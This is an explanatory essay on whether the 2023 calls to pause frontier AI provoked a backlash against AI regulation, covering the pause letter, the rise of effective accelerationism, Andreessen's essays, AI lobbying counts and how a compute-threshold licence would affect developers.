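# Did calls to pause frontier AI provoke a backlash against AI regulation?

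## What did the calls for a pause demand, and what would count as a backlash?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Since March 2023, campaigners, scientists and some technology executives have asked the companies that build these systems, and the governments that could restrain them, to halt, ban or deliberately slow their development, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. These requests are pause demands. The first of them attracted a great deal of attention but did not lead to a moratorium. By 2025 policy was moving towards deregulation, above all in the United States, which raises the question of whether pause demands strengthened those who wanted less regulation.

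Three developments in 2025 raise the question of a backlash. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. In February, governments at the third international AI summit, in Paris, emphasised investment, whereas the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had emphasised safety. During the same year, Republicans in Congress, and then the White House, tried to block US states' AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption.

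A backlash here means opposition that a demand provokes and that would otherwise have been weaker or absent. The second condition is the harder one to meet, because AI companies had reasons to resist regulation before anyone asked them to pause, and a president who had campaigned against his predecessor's policies had reasons to undo them. Calling the events of 2025 a backlash against the pause demands therefore implies that they would have gone differently or less far without those demands.

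### The letter, the essay and the one-sentence statement

The campaign began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up in 2014. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

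Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Institute added that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. But six months was a minimum, and nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large model met the safety standard. A hostile reader could therefore interpret the text as a call for an open-ended halt without distorting it much.

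The threshold was vague too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute answered in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers treat the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power. It said a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but did not name one.

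The same letter also listed policies that a government could have adopted in full without halting any training runs. The Institute asked for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The letter's web page is dated 22 March, but the text became public on 28 March, after someone broke the embargo on social media. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The count later passed 31,000.

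Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, thought the letter asked for far too little. In an essay for TIME that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the processors used to train AI. They would track every GPU sold, cap the computing power of any training run, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear states to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that reduced the risk of large training runs.

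Within days, a reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing. People who shared Yudkowsky's fears immediately argued over whether he had alienated sympathetic people in the industry. The Institute had proposed a delay with a negotiated restart, while Yudkowsky proposed a ban with military enforcement. But because both proposals appeared in the same week, opponents could easily treat them as one campaign.

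Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of guardrails, new institutions and cooperation between countries, but did not ask anyone to stop. A pause would have applied to the companies whose heads signed, so it is hard to read their signatures as a request for one.

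### Three positions that opponents often merged

The 2023 documents contain three positions. A pause demand, as in the TIME essay, is a request to stop building frontier AI. A risk warning, as in the May statement, is a claim that AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, without a request to stop. Moderate regulation, as in the second half of the March letter, means rules that let development continue, such as duties to report, test, disclose or pay for harm.

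People combined these positions in different ways. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, signed both the letter and the statement. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement and told the Senate he wanted to work with government. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wanted companies to answer for the harm their systems do, and rejected both the pause and the talk of extinction.

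Opponents cared less about these distinctions. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* is a sympathetic essay on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that has argued since May 2022 for building AI as fast as possible. It presents the pause letter and the extinction statement as signs of a single moral panic inside the technology industry. E/acc's followers called anyone they thought too cautious a "decel". Similarly, "doomer" began as a mocking name for people who expect an AI catastrophe, and opponents have extended it to people who want companies to file test results.

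The merging had some basis, since the Institute's letter combined a warning, a call for a pause and a list of ordinary rules. But it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an investor who attacks "doomers" may be objecting to a pause, or only to the prediction of extinction or to paperwork his company would have to complete. If he would have opposed the paperwork anyway, the call for a pause may have changed only the words he used to oppose it.

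### What political scientists mean by a backlash

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has given the most developed account of backlash. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, used the term for cases in which people or organisations mobilise against a policy during or after its enactment and weaken its supporters, even if they don't get it repealed. Some act because they expect material losses, others because they feel the policy shows too little respect for their values or standing. His examples include white resentment after the US civil rights laws and American businesses organising in the 1970s against fast-growing federal regulation. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traced backlashes to policies that impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are attached to.

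According to SoRelle's (2025) review of Patashnik's *Countermobilization*, a loss produces a backlash only if opponents have a motive, the means to organise, and an opportunity to be heard. The American system offers many opportunities, because a group that fails with one set of officials can try another. Patashnik also studied changes that provoked no backlash, including the deregulation of air traffic control, the rescue of the savings and loan banks, and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions.

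AI developers and their investors have had ample resources to organise against regulation, and they have many opportunities to do so in Washington and the fifty state capitals. The dispute is mostly about whether the pause demand gave them a reason to organise that moderate regulation would not have.

The theory fits the case imperfectly, because Patashnik wrote mainly about policies that governments enact, and no government enacted a pause. On SoRelle's reading, though, a perceived threat can be enough. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), a study of protest and Senate voting, offers a mechanism in which protest shows that a movement might win, and opposing voters turn out when organisations on their own side present that victory as a threat to them. On this account, even an unlikely pause could provoke a backlash if it was plausible enough for somebody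 to raise money by opposing it.

SoRelle's main objection to Patashnik is that if every group defending its income against a proposed rule counts as a backlash, the word covers most of ordinary politics. She suggests keeping it for people who fear a loss of status. Her definition would, oddly, include the accelerationists who were disheartened to see fellow engineers turn timid but exclude a company lobbying against liability for its products. A causal claim depends instead on whether the opposition would have been as strong without the demand for a pause, and the answer could be yes or no whether opponents were defending their status or their income.

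People who face a demand also normally resist it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which workers, students, campaigners or regulators pressed a concrete demand about an AI system. The organisations they challenged often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the challenge or offered small concessions. The sample excludes manifestos and covers only cases where somebody made a demand, so it cannot show how those organisations behave when nobody does. But it does suggest that hostile replies from AI companies are too common to be strong evidence of a backlash.

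Journalists use the word "backlash" even more loosely. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, published in the days after the letter, reports criticism of it. Most of the critics it quotes were academics who thought the letter was hype and worried about harms AI was already doing, not the people who would try to block state AI laws in 2025.

### Four ways a demand can help its opponents

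First, a call for a pause can threaten interests that then organise. A pause would have fallen on very few companies, and the Institute offered this as a reassurance, saying its call addressed "a very small pool of actors". Politically, that is closer to a warning sign, because several theories of politics, as SoRelle notes, expect the people who bear concentrated costs to be the most active. The laboratories' investors, their chipmakers and the start-ups that build on their models could also lose money in a pause without being its target. If the calls led these interests to organise, there should be evidence of new groups, spending and lobbyists, and a halt should be among their stated fears.

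Opponents can also use the extreme demand to discredit a mild one. Experiments have found that a movement's more extreme wing can either help or harm its moderates, which scholars of social movements call a radical flank effect. Opponents of AI regulation had unusually good material for this tactic. The Institute's list of moderate measures included tracking large pools of computing power, and Yudkowsky's plan for a worldwide shutdown also depended on tracking GPUs. A lobbyist opposing a modest reporting rule could therefore say, accurately, that a shutdown would need the same machinery.

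A third effect is to prompt a rival argument that moderates then have to answer, in this case about China. The Institute anticipated it, writing in its answers to questions that nobody wins by launching uncontrollable systems and that six months would not be long enough for other countries to catch up. The second reply weakens as the pause gets longer and fails for an indefinite moratorium, which is presumably why Yudkowsky insisted on a worldwide agreement and on force against countries outside it. Opponents of regulation gained from the exchange either way, because once the debate was about who would be ahead after a halt, supporters of safety testing had to explain why testing was different.

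The letter also put off allies who might have joined a broader coalition. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published a reply by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, whose paper the Institute had cited in support of the letter. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarking, and had proposed some of them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and they accused the Institute of ignoring exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. Bender urged policymakers to ignore the letter. The critics still supported regulation, and their reply ends with a call for rules that protect people from the companies. But the quarrel divided supporters of regulation when legislators were first hearing about the subject. Whether opponents of regulation gained anything from that is harder to establish than the other three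 effects, because a coalition that never formed leaves no records.

### Five tests

Each of these effects is plausible, and plausibility is cheap. Five tests help to separate a backlash from opposition that merely arrived later.

| Test | What would support a backlash | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opposition appears, or clearly grows, after 28 March 2023 | The same people had the same arguments and money before |
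| Whom opponents name | The letter, the TIME essay or the people behind them | Regulators, rival companies or the other party |
| The reasons they give | A halt or slowdown of AI | Cost, liability, or laws that differ from state to state |
| Rival causes | Nothing else explains the size or date of the change | An election or a commercial interest explains it alone |
| Comparison | Opposition is weaker where nobody asked for a pause | It is just as strong there |

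Timing is the easiest test of whether the letter caused something, but it is also easy to misuse. Three days after the letter came out, the Institute cited two events of that week as signs of momentum: an advocacy group had asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO had called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The Institute linked the complaint to the letter only by timing, and the group may well have been working on it before the letter appeared. The Institute also claimed that UNESCO had used the letter to urge its members on, but those members had adopted the principles in question in November 2021, so the letter could at most have added some urgency. People who blame the letter for everything that went wrong for AI regulation after March 2023 also rely on timing. Those setbacks also followed the release of GPT-4 and the rush of money into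 AI that came with it, so timing alone can't show that the letter caused them.

Explicit references to the pause by opponents of regulation are better evidence, but a lobbyist who wants to defeat a reporting rule has reason to talk about airstrikes whether or not they influenced his decision to lobby. His speeches show that the extreme demand was useful to him. Evidence that it motivated him would be something he did soon after the letter, such as founding a group or spending money, with the pause as the stated target. Stated reasons need the same caution, because people choose them for an audience. The same person may talk about China to a senator and paperwork to a start-up founder in the same week.

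Finding another cause rarely settles whether the pause demands mattered. If Trump's victory in the 2024 election was enough to end Biden's AI order, the demands were not necessary for that result, though they may still have affected how quickly it came or what replaced the order. The claim that the demands contributed something is much harder to refute than the claim that they were necessary, so it is less informative unless someone can say roughly how much they contributed.

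The last of the five, comparison, is the most informative and the hardest to carry out, because we can't observe a United States in which the Institute never published its letter. Other cases are partial substitutes. American business organised in the 1970s against ordinary rules that governments had passed, so industries do this without the prospect of a shutdown. If the investors who fought AI rules had used the same methods against rules on some other technology, the letter would explain little about their conduct. Countries and policy questions where the pause demand never became prominent can also serve as comparisons. So can Patashnik's quiet cases, because a theory that finds a backlash even after demands that nobody resisted can't explain why some demands provoke one and others don't.

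## Did the 2023 pause letter create the accelerationist movement?

The Future of Life Institute's letter did not create e/acc, which was already ten months old when the letter appeared. The letter may have helped the movement, then a small group of anonymous Twitter users, win over investors and founders. That is harder to judge, because ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter and the extinction statement all appeared within six months, and any of them could have drawn attention to people who wanted faster AI development.

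### What the founders wrote in 2022

The people who started e/acc met in late-night voice chats on Twitter early in the Covid pandemic. Many worked for large technology companies and, according to The New Atlantis, found their employers unambitious. They used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting in trouble at work. In May 2022 one of them, who posted as Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism" in a tweet he later admitted was partly a joke. The name was a jab at effective altruism, the philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Many early readers were baffled. Timnit Gebru, who later rejected the pause letter too, called the group "absolutely bonkers".

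Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from the physics claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy, and that life spreads because it does this well. They saw evolution, intelligence, companies and states as later versions of the same process, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that sends resources wherever they are most useful. They argued that regulators can't steer such a system because they see only part of it and reason about it with models that are too simple. They also argued that rules suppress the variety a civilisation needs to adapt. They thought letting the market find uses for a new technology was "much better than fear-mongering".

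The argument is weak where it moves from what the universe does to what people should do. One reader objected in a comment on the post that a doctor could use the same reasoning to let a cancer patient die, since the nutrients in her body would feed younger living things.

The founders of e/acc already had opponents before anyone proposed a six-month pause. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contrasts their view with that of "anti-AGI factions of EA", meaning effective altruists who opposed building artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do. It ends with counter-arguments to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" and doesn't mention a six-month pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had been working on the dangers of advanced AI since 2005, and his followers had debated them online for years, so if e/acc was a backlash from the start, it was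 a backlash against that community's ideas.

Its founders also didn't reject all work on safety. Bayeslord, who was anonymous like Jezos, said that making AI systems reliable was valuable engineering, and that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". He was objecting to who would control AI as well as to how fast it should develop.

### How researchers answered the letter

The first prominent replies to the letter came from established AI researchers. On 7 April 2023, ten days after the letter became public, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng held an online conversation to argue against a six-month pause. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ng had co-founded Google's main deep-learning team. LeCun accepted rules for products that reach the public but opposed rules on research and development. He also thought it was too early to design safeguards for human-level systems,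 which nobody yet knew how to build. Ng argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that letting them halt a technology they did not understand would harm competition and set a terrible precedent.

Ng and LeCun had both formed their opinions of the risk before the letter. Ng had said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2019 LeCun had co-written an article arguing that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people. Commercial interest doesn't obviously explain LeCun's reply either, because a halt above the level of GPT-4 would have given Meta, which was behind OpenAI, time to catch up. But the letter moved them from disputing a prediction to opposing a policy, together and in public. The pause demand provoked their response more clearly than any other in 2023, though both men accepted some regulation.

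Counter-petitions followed the same pattern. Within days of the pause letter, LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open data for training AI, asked governments to fund an international computing centre to train large open models and study their safety, roughly the opposite of a pause. In July the British professional body for computing, BCS, collected more than a thousand signatures for a letter that called AI a force for good and not an existential threat. The letter was aimed more at the extinction warning than at the pause, and it asked for professional standards and properly funded regulation. At the end of October, as governments gathered for the British summit, LeCun and Ng signed a statement organised by Mozilla in defence of openly released models. Its signatories conceded that open models carry risks but argued that tight control would be worse.

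The AI ethics researchers, including Gebru and Emily Bender, had a different objection to the Institute's letter. They thought it distracted from present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the wider dispute between the ethics camp and people who work on extinction risk. Researchers in the ethics camp mostly think an uncontrollable AI is very improbable. They suspect that talk of extinction diverts money and regulators' attention, and even helps AI companies recruit. People who work on extinction risk reply that their critics dismiss it without arguing against it. The paper treats both camps as stereotypes and reports that members of each support strong regulation and many of the same proposals. It also found that the tension had existed for several years and that open letters and press attention made it more visible.

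The letter also drew criticism from supporters of regulation, who had no wish to help accelerationists. They may have helped them anyway, since an investor could now cite prominent AI researchers, including one who disliked the industry, against the claim that machines might kill everyone. But Marc Andreessen, who became the most important investor among e/acc's supporters, made little use of the distinction between these critics and doomers. In his first essay on the subject, he listed "AI ethicist" among the jobs of people who are paid to be doomers.

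### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen co-created an early web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, a16z published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that every important technology provokes a moral panic and that the panic over AI was now in full swing. Such panics, he wrote, produce reform movements made up of "Baptists", who sincerely want to protect the public, and "Bootleggers", who want rules that protect them from competitors. The terms come from Prohibition, when both groups gained from a ban on alcohol. He argued that the bootleggers tend to win, and gave the example of the 2010 banking reform, which politicians sold as a cure for banks that were too big to fail and which, he wrote, left those banks much larger.

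Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This is an odd position for a friend of e/acc, because Jezos and bayeslord had written that they had no particular allegiance to biological life and expected consciousness to move into other materials. Andreessen's case for going faster depends on AI remaining a tool.

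His other objection was that warnings of extinction can't be tested, yet the people making them were asking society to adopt "a precautionary stance that may require large amounts of physical violence and death". He also thought a ban would be hopeless to enforce, since anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open software. He imagined enforcement by a world government watching every computer and armed men in black helicopters seizing GPUs. He preferred to use existing criminal law against people who misuse AI, use AI itself for defence, and develop it quickly enough to stay ahead of China.

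Andreessen was attacking a much more drastic demand than the Institute's. The restrictions he criticized extend to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", which come from Yudkowsky's essay in TIME. He did not examine a six-month pause with a negotiated restart, or the audits and liability rules that the letter proposed alongside it. Reporters still connected Andreessen's essay with the pause proposal, as when SiliconANGLE (2023) introduced it by contrasting him with people who wanted to pause AI development.

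Later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he explained why he had written it. He said a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and demands for laws had grown to the point where he felt he "couldn't just let that continue". It also bothered him that some of the people raising the alarm had helped invent the technology, because the public would assume they could foresee its effects. He thought nuclear physicists had shown that great scientists can have terrible political judgement.

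These are the best available statements of Andreessen's motive, and they suggest he was responding to the politicians' reaction and the scientists' prestige. Neither depended on the demand for a pause, though Yoshua Bengio's signature on the letter added to the alarm's prestige. Andreessen also had money at stake. The interviewer, who mostly agreed with him, said he usually avoided venture capitalists as guests because they tend to talk up their own investments. When the interviewer asked which testable hypothesis supported his side, Andreessen fell short of his own standard of evidence. He asked in reply whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers", but their behavior is weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet.

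Four months later, on 16 October, Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which contains more declarations and fewer arguments than his June essay. He now treated slowing AI as a moral offence. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and deaths that AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". His list of enemies included "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should prove a technology safe before they use it.

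A critic in Fortune (2023) called the murder line a straw man and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The criticism is mostly fair. The Institute had said that it did not want a pause on AI in general, and even Yudkowsky was willing to consider an exception for systems trained only on biology, though he would have dropped it if it complicated a shutdown. Still, a halt to general-purpose models would delay whatever those models might do for medicine, so the accusation has some basis, and defenders of a pause have to show that the delay is justified.

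In his manifesto, Andreessen listed "existential risk" with sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics and "trust and safety" as names for a campaign against technology that he claimed had begun sixty years earlier, long before the letter. 404 Media noted that he had been publishing similar essays since 2011 and thought they served to support his investments. The call for a pause gave him a new example of an old complaint. By October, though, he was naming deceleration as an enemy, using the vocabulary of e/acc and calling its founder a "patron saint" of techno-optimism.

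### Who took up the label, and when

By then e/acc had some well-known supporters, most notably Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. The New Atlantis also named a founder of Notion and a founder of Intercom, two business software companies that were not set up to build AI, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official. Some of them added "e/acc" to their names on Twitter. Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, counted several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures who had begun to align themselves with the movement.

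There is little data on when e/acc grew. Santiago Cortés wrote in *E/acc rising* that effective altruism was giving way to e/acc as one fashion season gives way to the next, but that impression doesn't show whether the change began before or after the March letter. Search data would help little, since few people had heard of the phrase before 2023. A better test would be to use archived Twitter profiles to find the week in which each investor added the label, then compare those dates with the letter, the release of GPT-4 and the extinction statement. Press coverage gives a rougher idea. Business reporters were describing Andreessen as a convert by late July 2023, and most of the well-known profiles of the movement date from October to December. This timing is consistent with rapid growth after the letter, but equally with rapid growth after ChatGPT that journalists were slow to cover.

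Venture funding had fallen steeply from its peak by 2022, and AI was the only part of the industry that still looked like a boom. Investors would therefore have welcomed a philosophy of building faster even if no one had proposed a pause.

The musician Grimes thought the influence ran the other way. In March 2023 she told e/acc's founders in a Twitter voice chat that they were frightening people and causing non-profits "to panic" and "agitate for government regulation". She also warned them that powerful people were watching. This is one celebrity's remark, and nobody has shown that it was true of the letter's organisers. But if she was even partly right, the accelerationists and the people who wanted a pause were provoking each other, and a backlash theory that starts on 28 March leaves out e/acc's earlier provocation.

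Party politics had little to do with the movement at this stage. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. When a critic gave an unflattering account of accelerationism, Tan tweeted in reply that he was "a moderate Democrat and centrist" and that e/acc was nonpartisan. Xenogothic, a blogger from an older and more radical accelerationist scene, reproduced the tweet in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), found it very funny, and thought centrism was exactly what was wrong with e/acc.

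### Was it really about AI safety?

In her New Atlantis essay, Nadia Asparouhova says she thinks the quarrel over AI safety can't explain why e/acc became popular, because many of the people who liked it did not work on AI. She traces its popularity to the criticism of technology companies that grew during the 2010s and became much harsher after the 2016 election, when politicians blamed social media for Donald Trump's victory. People in the industry had thought they were well liked, and they reacted to the criticism in different ways. Some became critics themselves, some moved to the political right, and others founded a movement to study how societies make progress. In her account, e/acc offered engineers relief from the shame they felt at being criticized. Jezos described it in almost the same way, saying that people at large companies had absorbed the idea that they were bad and that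 he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes".

Much of the evidence fits her account. The founders were already talking in 2020, and their first complaint was about their employers' bureaucracy. Andreessen told Stratechery that critics had dismissed his industry as trivial for years, then spent the last ten years calling it evil. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) likewise presents the October manifesto as his answer to a decade of blame for inequality, misinformation and reckless disruption.

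Asparouhova's reading has two weaknesses. First, it relies heavily on the founders' own story, and people who start a movement prefer to remember themselves as misunderstood builders. The investor Joe Lonsdale gave that story a different emphasis in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, where he introduced e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". Second, and more seriously, a resentment that had existed since 2016 can't by itself explain a surge in 2023. Asparouhova herself suggests a trigger when she describes e/acc as a reaction to technologists who had begun to worry in public about their own work, above all in the pause letter and the extinction statement.

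Her account therefore does more to explain who was receptive than to rule out the letter as a cause. Criticism of the industry had left many founders wanting someone to defend them. In the spring of 2023, Elon Musk, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories joined the critics, and people who would have ignored another complaint from outside the industry could not easily ignore theirs.

### The crisis at OpenAI

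On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had links to effective altruism, and many accelerationists concluded that believers in AI risk had tried to wreck the most successful company in the field. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, dates e/acc's arrival in the mainstream to this episode. She argued in *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both offer thin philosophical justifications for Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

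The board had not asked for a pause, and a law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concern about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The accelerationists' version spread anyway, because it turned an abstract argument into a story in which the victim won. It also seemed to confirm their claim that people worried about extinction would use power over a company if they got it. This could have happened without the letter, but the public had learned who was on each side from the months of argument that followed it.

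On 1 December Forbes reported that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, a start-up developing a new kind of computing hardware for AI. Verdon had not wanted his name made public, but reporters had his voice compared with recordings of Jezos. The report showed that the movement's founder, like its best-known investor, had a business interest in a fast and lightly regulated AI industry. That same month Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", a phrase that had begun as a joke in May 2022. She said AI was too dangerous for an approach that accepted breaking things.

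The letter seems to have been one of several things that made accelerationism popular, rather than its cause. It prompted the reply from LeCun and Ng and probably brought e/acc some recruits. But ChatGPT had already given investors a reason to care about AI, and e/acc's founders had chosen their opponents before anyone asked for a pause. Andreessen's essays would have lost some of their best lines without Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes, but he would very likely have written something similar once Washington began to talk about regulation. The surviving evidence isn't enough to measure how much the letter added.

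## Did fear of a pause bring investors and AI companies into politics?

Investors and AI companies seem to have entered politics mainly over concerns other than a pause, although some of their activity looks like a reaction to the pause campaign. The number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI nearly tripled in 2023, the year of the pause letter, but most of the new lobbying clients did not build frontier AI. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture firm had published Andreessen's case against the "doomers", endorsed Donald Trump. But the investors who explained what worried them talked far more about licences, liability, cryptocurrency and taxes than about a halt.

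### Who started lobbying

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, produces the most widely cited count of organisations lobbying on AI. It searches lobbyists' mandatory quarterly disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, put the total at 158 organisations in 2022 and 451 in 2023. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, gave a slightly higher OpenSecrets figure of 460 for 2023. A later OpenSecrets analysis, available on Truthout as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found that the number grew 44 percent in 2024 and was 774 in 2025.

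*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, uses a broader definition that includes self-driving cars and facial recognition. It therefore starts from a higher base, but it also shows a sudden jump in 2023 after four fairly flat years.

| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Organisations lobbying on AI and related issues (Public Citizen) |
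|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 272 |
| 2023 | 451 to 460 | 566 |
| 2024 | about 650 (from the 44 percent growth rate) | no comparable count |
| 2025 | 774 | no comparable count |

Of the 566 clients that Public Citizen counted as lobbying on AI in 2023, only 99 were technology companies. The total had risen by 294 in a year, so even if none of those 99 had lobbied on AI before, about two-thirds of the rise would have come from outside the technology industry. The other clients included banks, universities, carmakers, hospitals, broadcasters and defence contractors. Few of the 99 technology companies can have been training frontier models, since only a handful of companies could afford to. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists, followed by Intuit, which makes tax software.

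Some of the growth in AI lobbying was relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that people who already lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists.

The timing of the rise in AI lobbying doesn't point to the letter in particular. Public Citizen counted 323 lobbyists who approached the White House about AI in the first quarter of 2023, which ended three days after the letter became public. By the fourth quarter there were 931. Public Citizen attributes the year's growth to the spread of the technology and to Biden's October executive order, which assigned AI work to many federal agencies and so gave lobbyists more officials to approach.

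Companies closer to the frontier also spent more. According to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 with $260,000 and spent $1.7 million in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz went from $950,000 to $1.7 million over the same period. ByteDance spent $10.2 million in 2024 while it fought a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The comparison is rough because ByteDance is much larger than either company, but it shows what a company may spend when it faces a shutdown. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were spending like companies following a new policy issue.

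Lobbyists in Washington mostly argued about things other than a pause. The Associated Press found that most AI lobbyists wanted to convince Congress that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI Act. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who follows AI closely, said the constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done". The first argument is a reply to risk warnings, and the second is an objection to moderate regulation. Safety campaigners lobbied too, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm had its own lobbyist in Washington. But Max Tegmark compared academics' efforts to be heard over the industry with talking in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

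By 2024, IBM and its allies were lobbying against licences for frontier AI rather than a pause. They had spent months talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article from that year, quotes him calling licences "the wrong path" and saying his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots". His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, said that being scared of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate and that he needed to know what harm Congress would be trying to stop.

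### What a licence would have done

In May 2023 Sam Altman himself suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a group of researchers that included several at OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licences as one way to enforce them. Most licensing proposals used the amount of computation in a training run to decide who needed a licence, because regulators can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

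Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations, a scale that would have cost roughly $100 million in 2024. To get the licence, a developer must show that the model will not help people make weapons of mass destruction, even after someone modifies it. Applying costs $5 million and takes six months.

A large laboratory could manage this. The application would add 5 percent to the cost of the training run, and the company would have income from existing products while it waited. It would keep the trained model on its own servers, where it could filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something went wrong. It might even benefit, since its challengers would have to wait too.

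An ordinary start-up that trains a $5 million model, or builds a product on another company's, would not need a licence. A start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier would have to raise $100 million without knowing whether the regulator would let it spend the money, then pay its staff for six months with little or nothing to sell. Few start-ups get that far, but venture capitalists make most of their money from the few that do, so they can see a threat in a rule that would never affect most of the companies they fund.

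The licence would be hardest to meet for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't filter requests to copies on other people's computers, recall those copies, or stop users from removing the safeguards. It could satisfy the licence only if the model had no dangerous abilities to begin with. As models became more capable, fewer would qualify, and the licence would in effect become a ban on open releases above the threshold. Start-ups that had relied on free models would then have to buy access from the large laboratories.

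A fixed threshold would also cover more developers over time. If the price of computation halved every two years, a $100 million run would cost $25 million after four years and about $3 million after ten. Opponents saw this as regulation gradually extending to small firms. Supporters could answer that a model able to help with a biological weapon is no safer just because more people can afford to train it.

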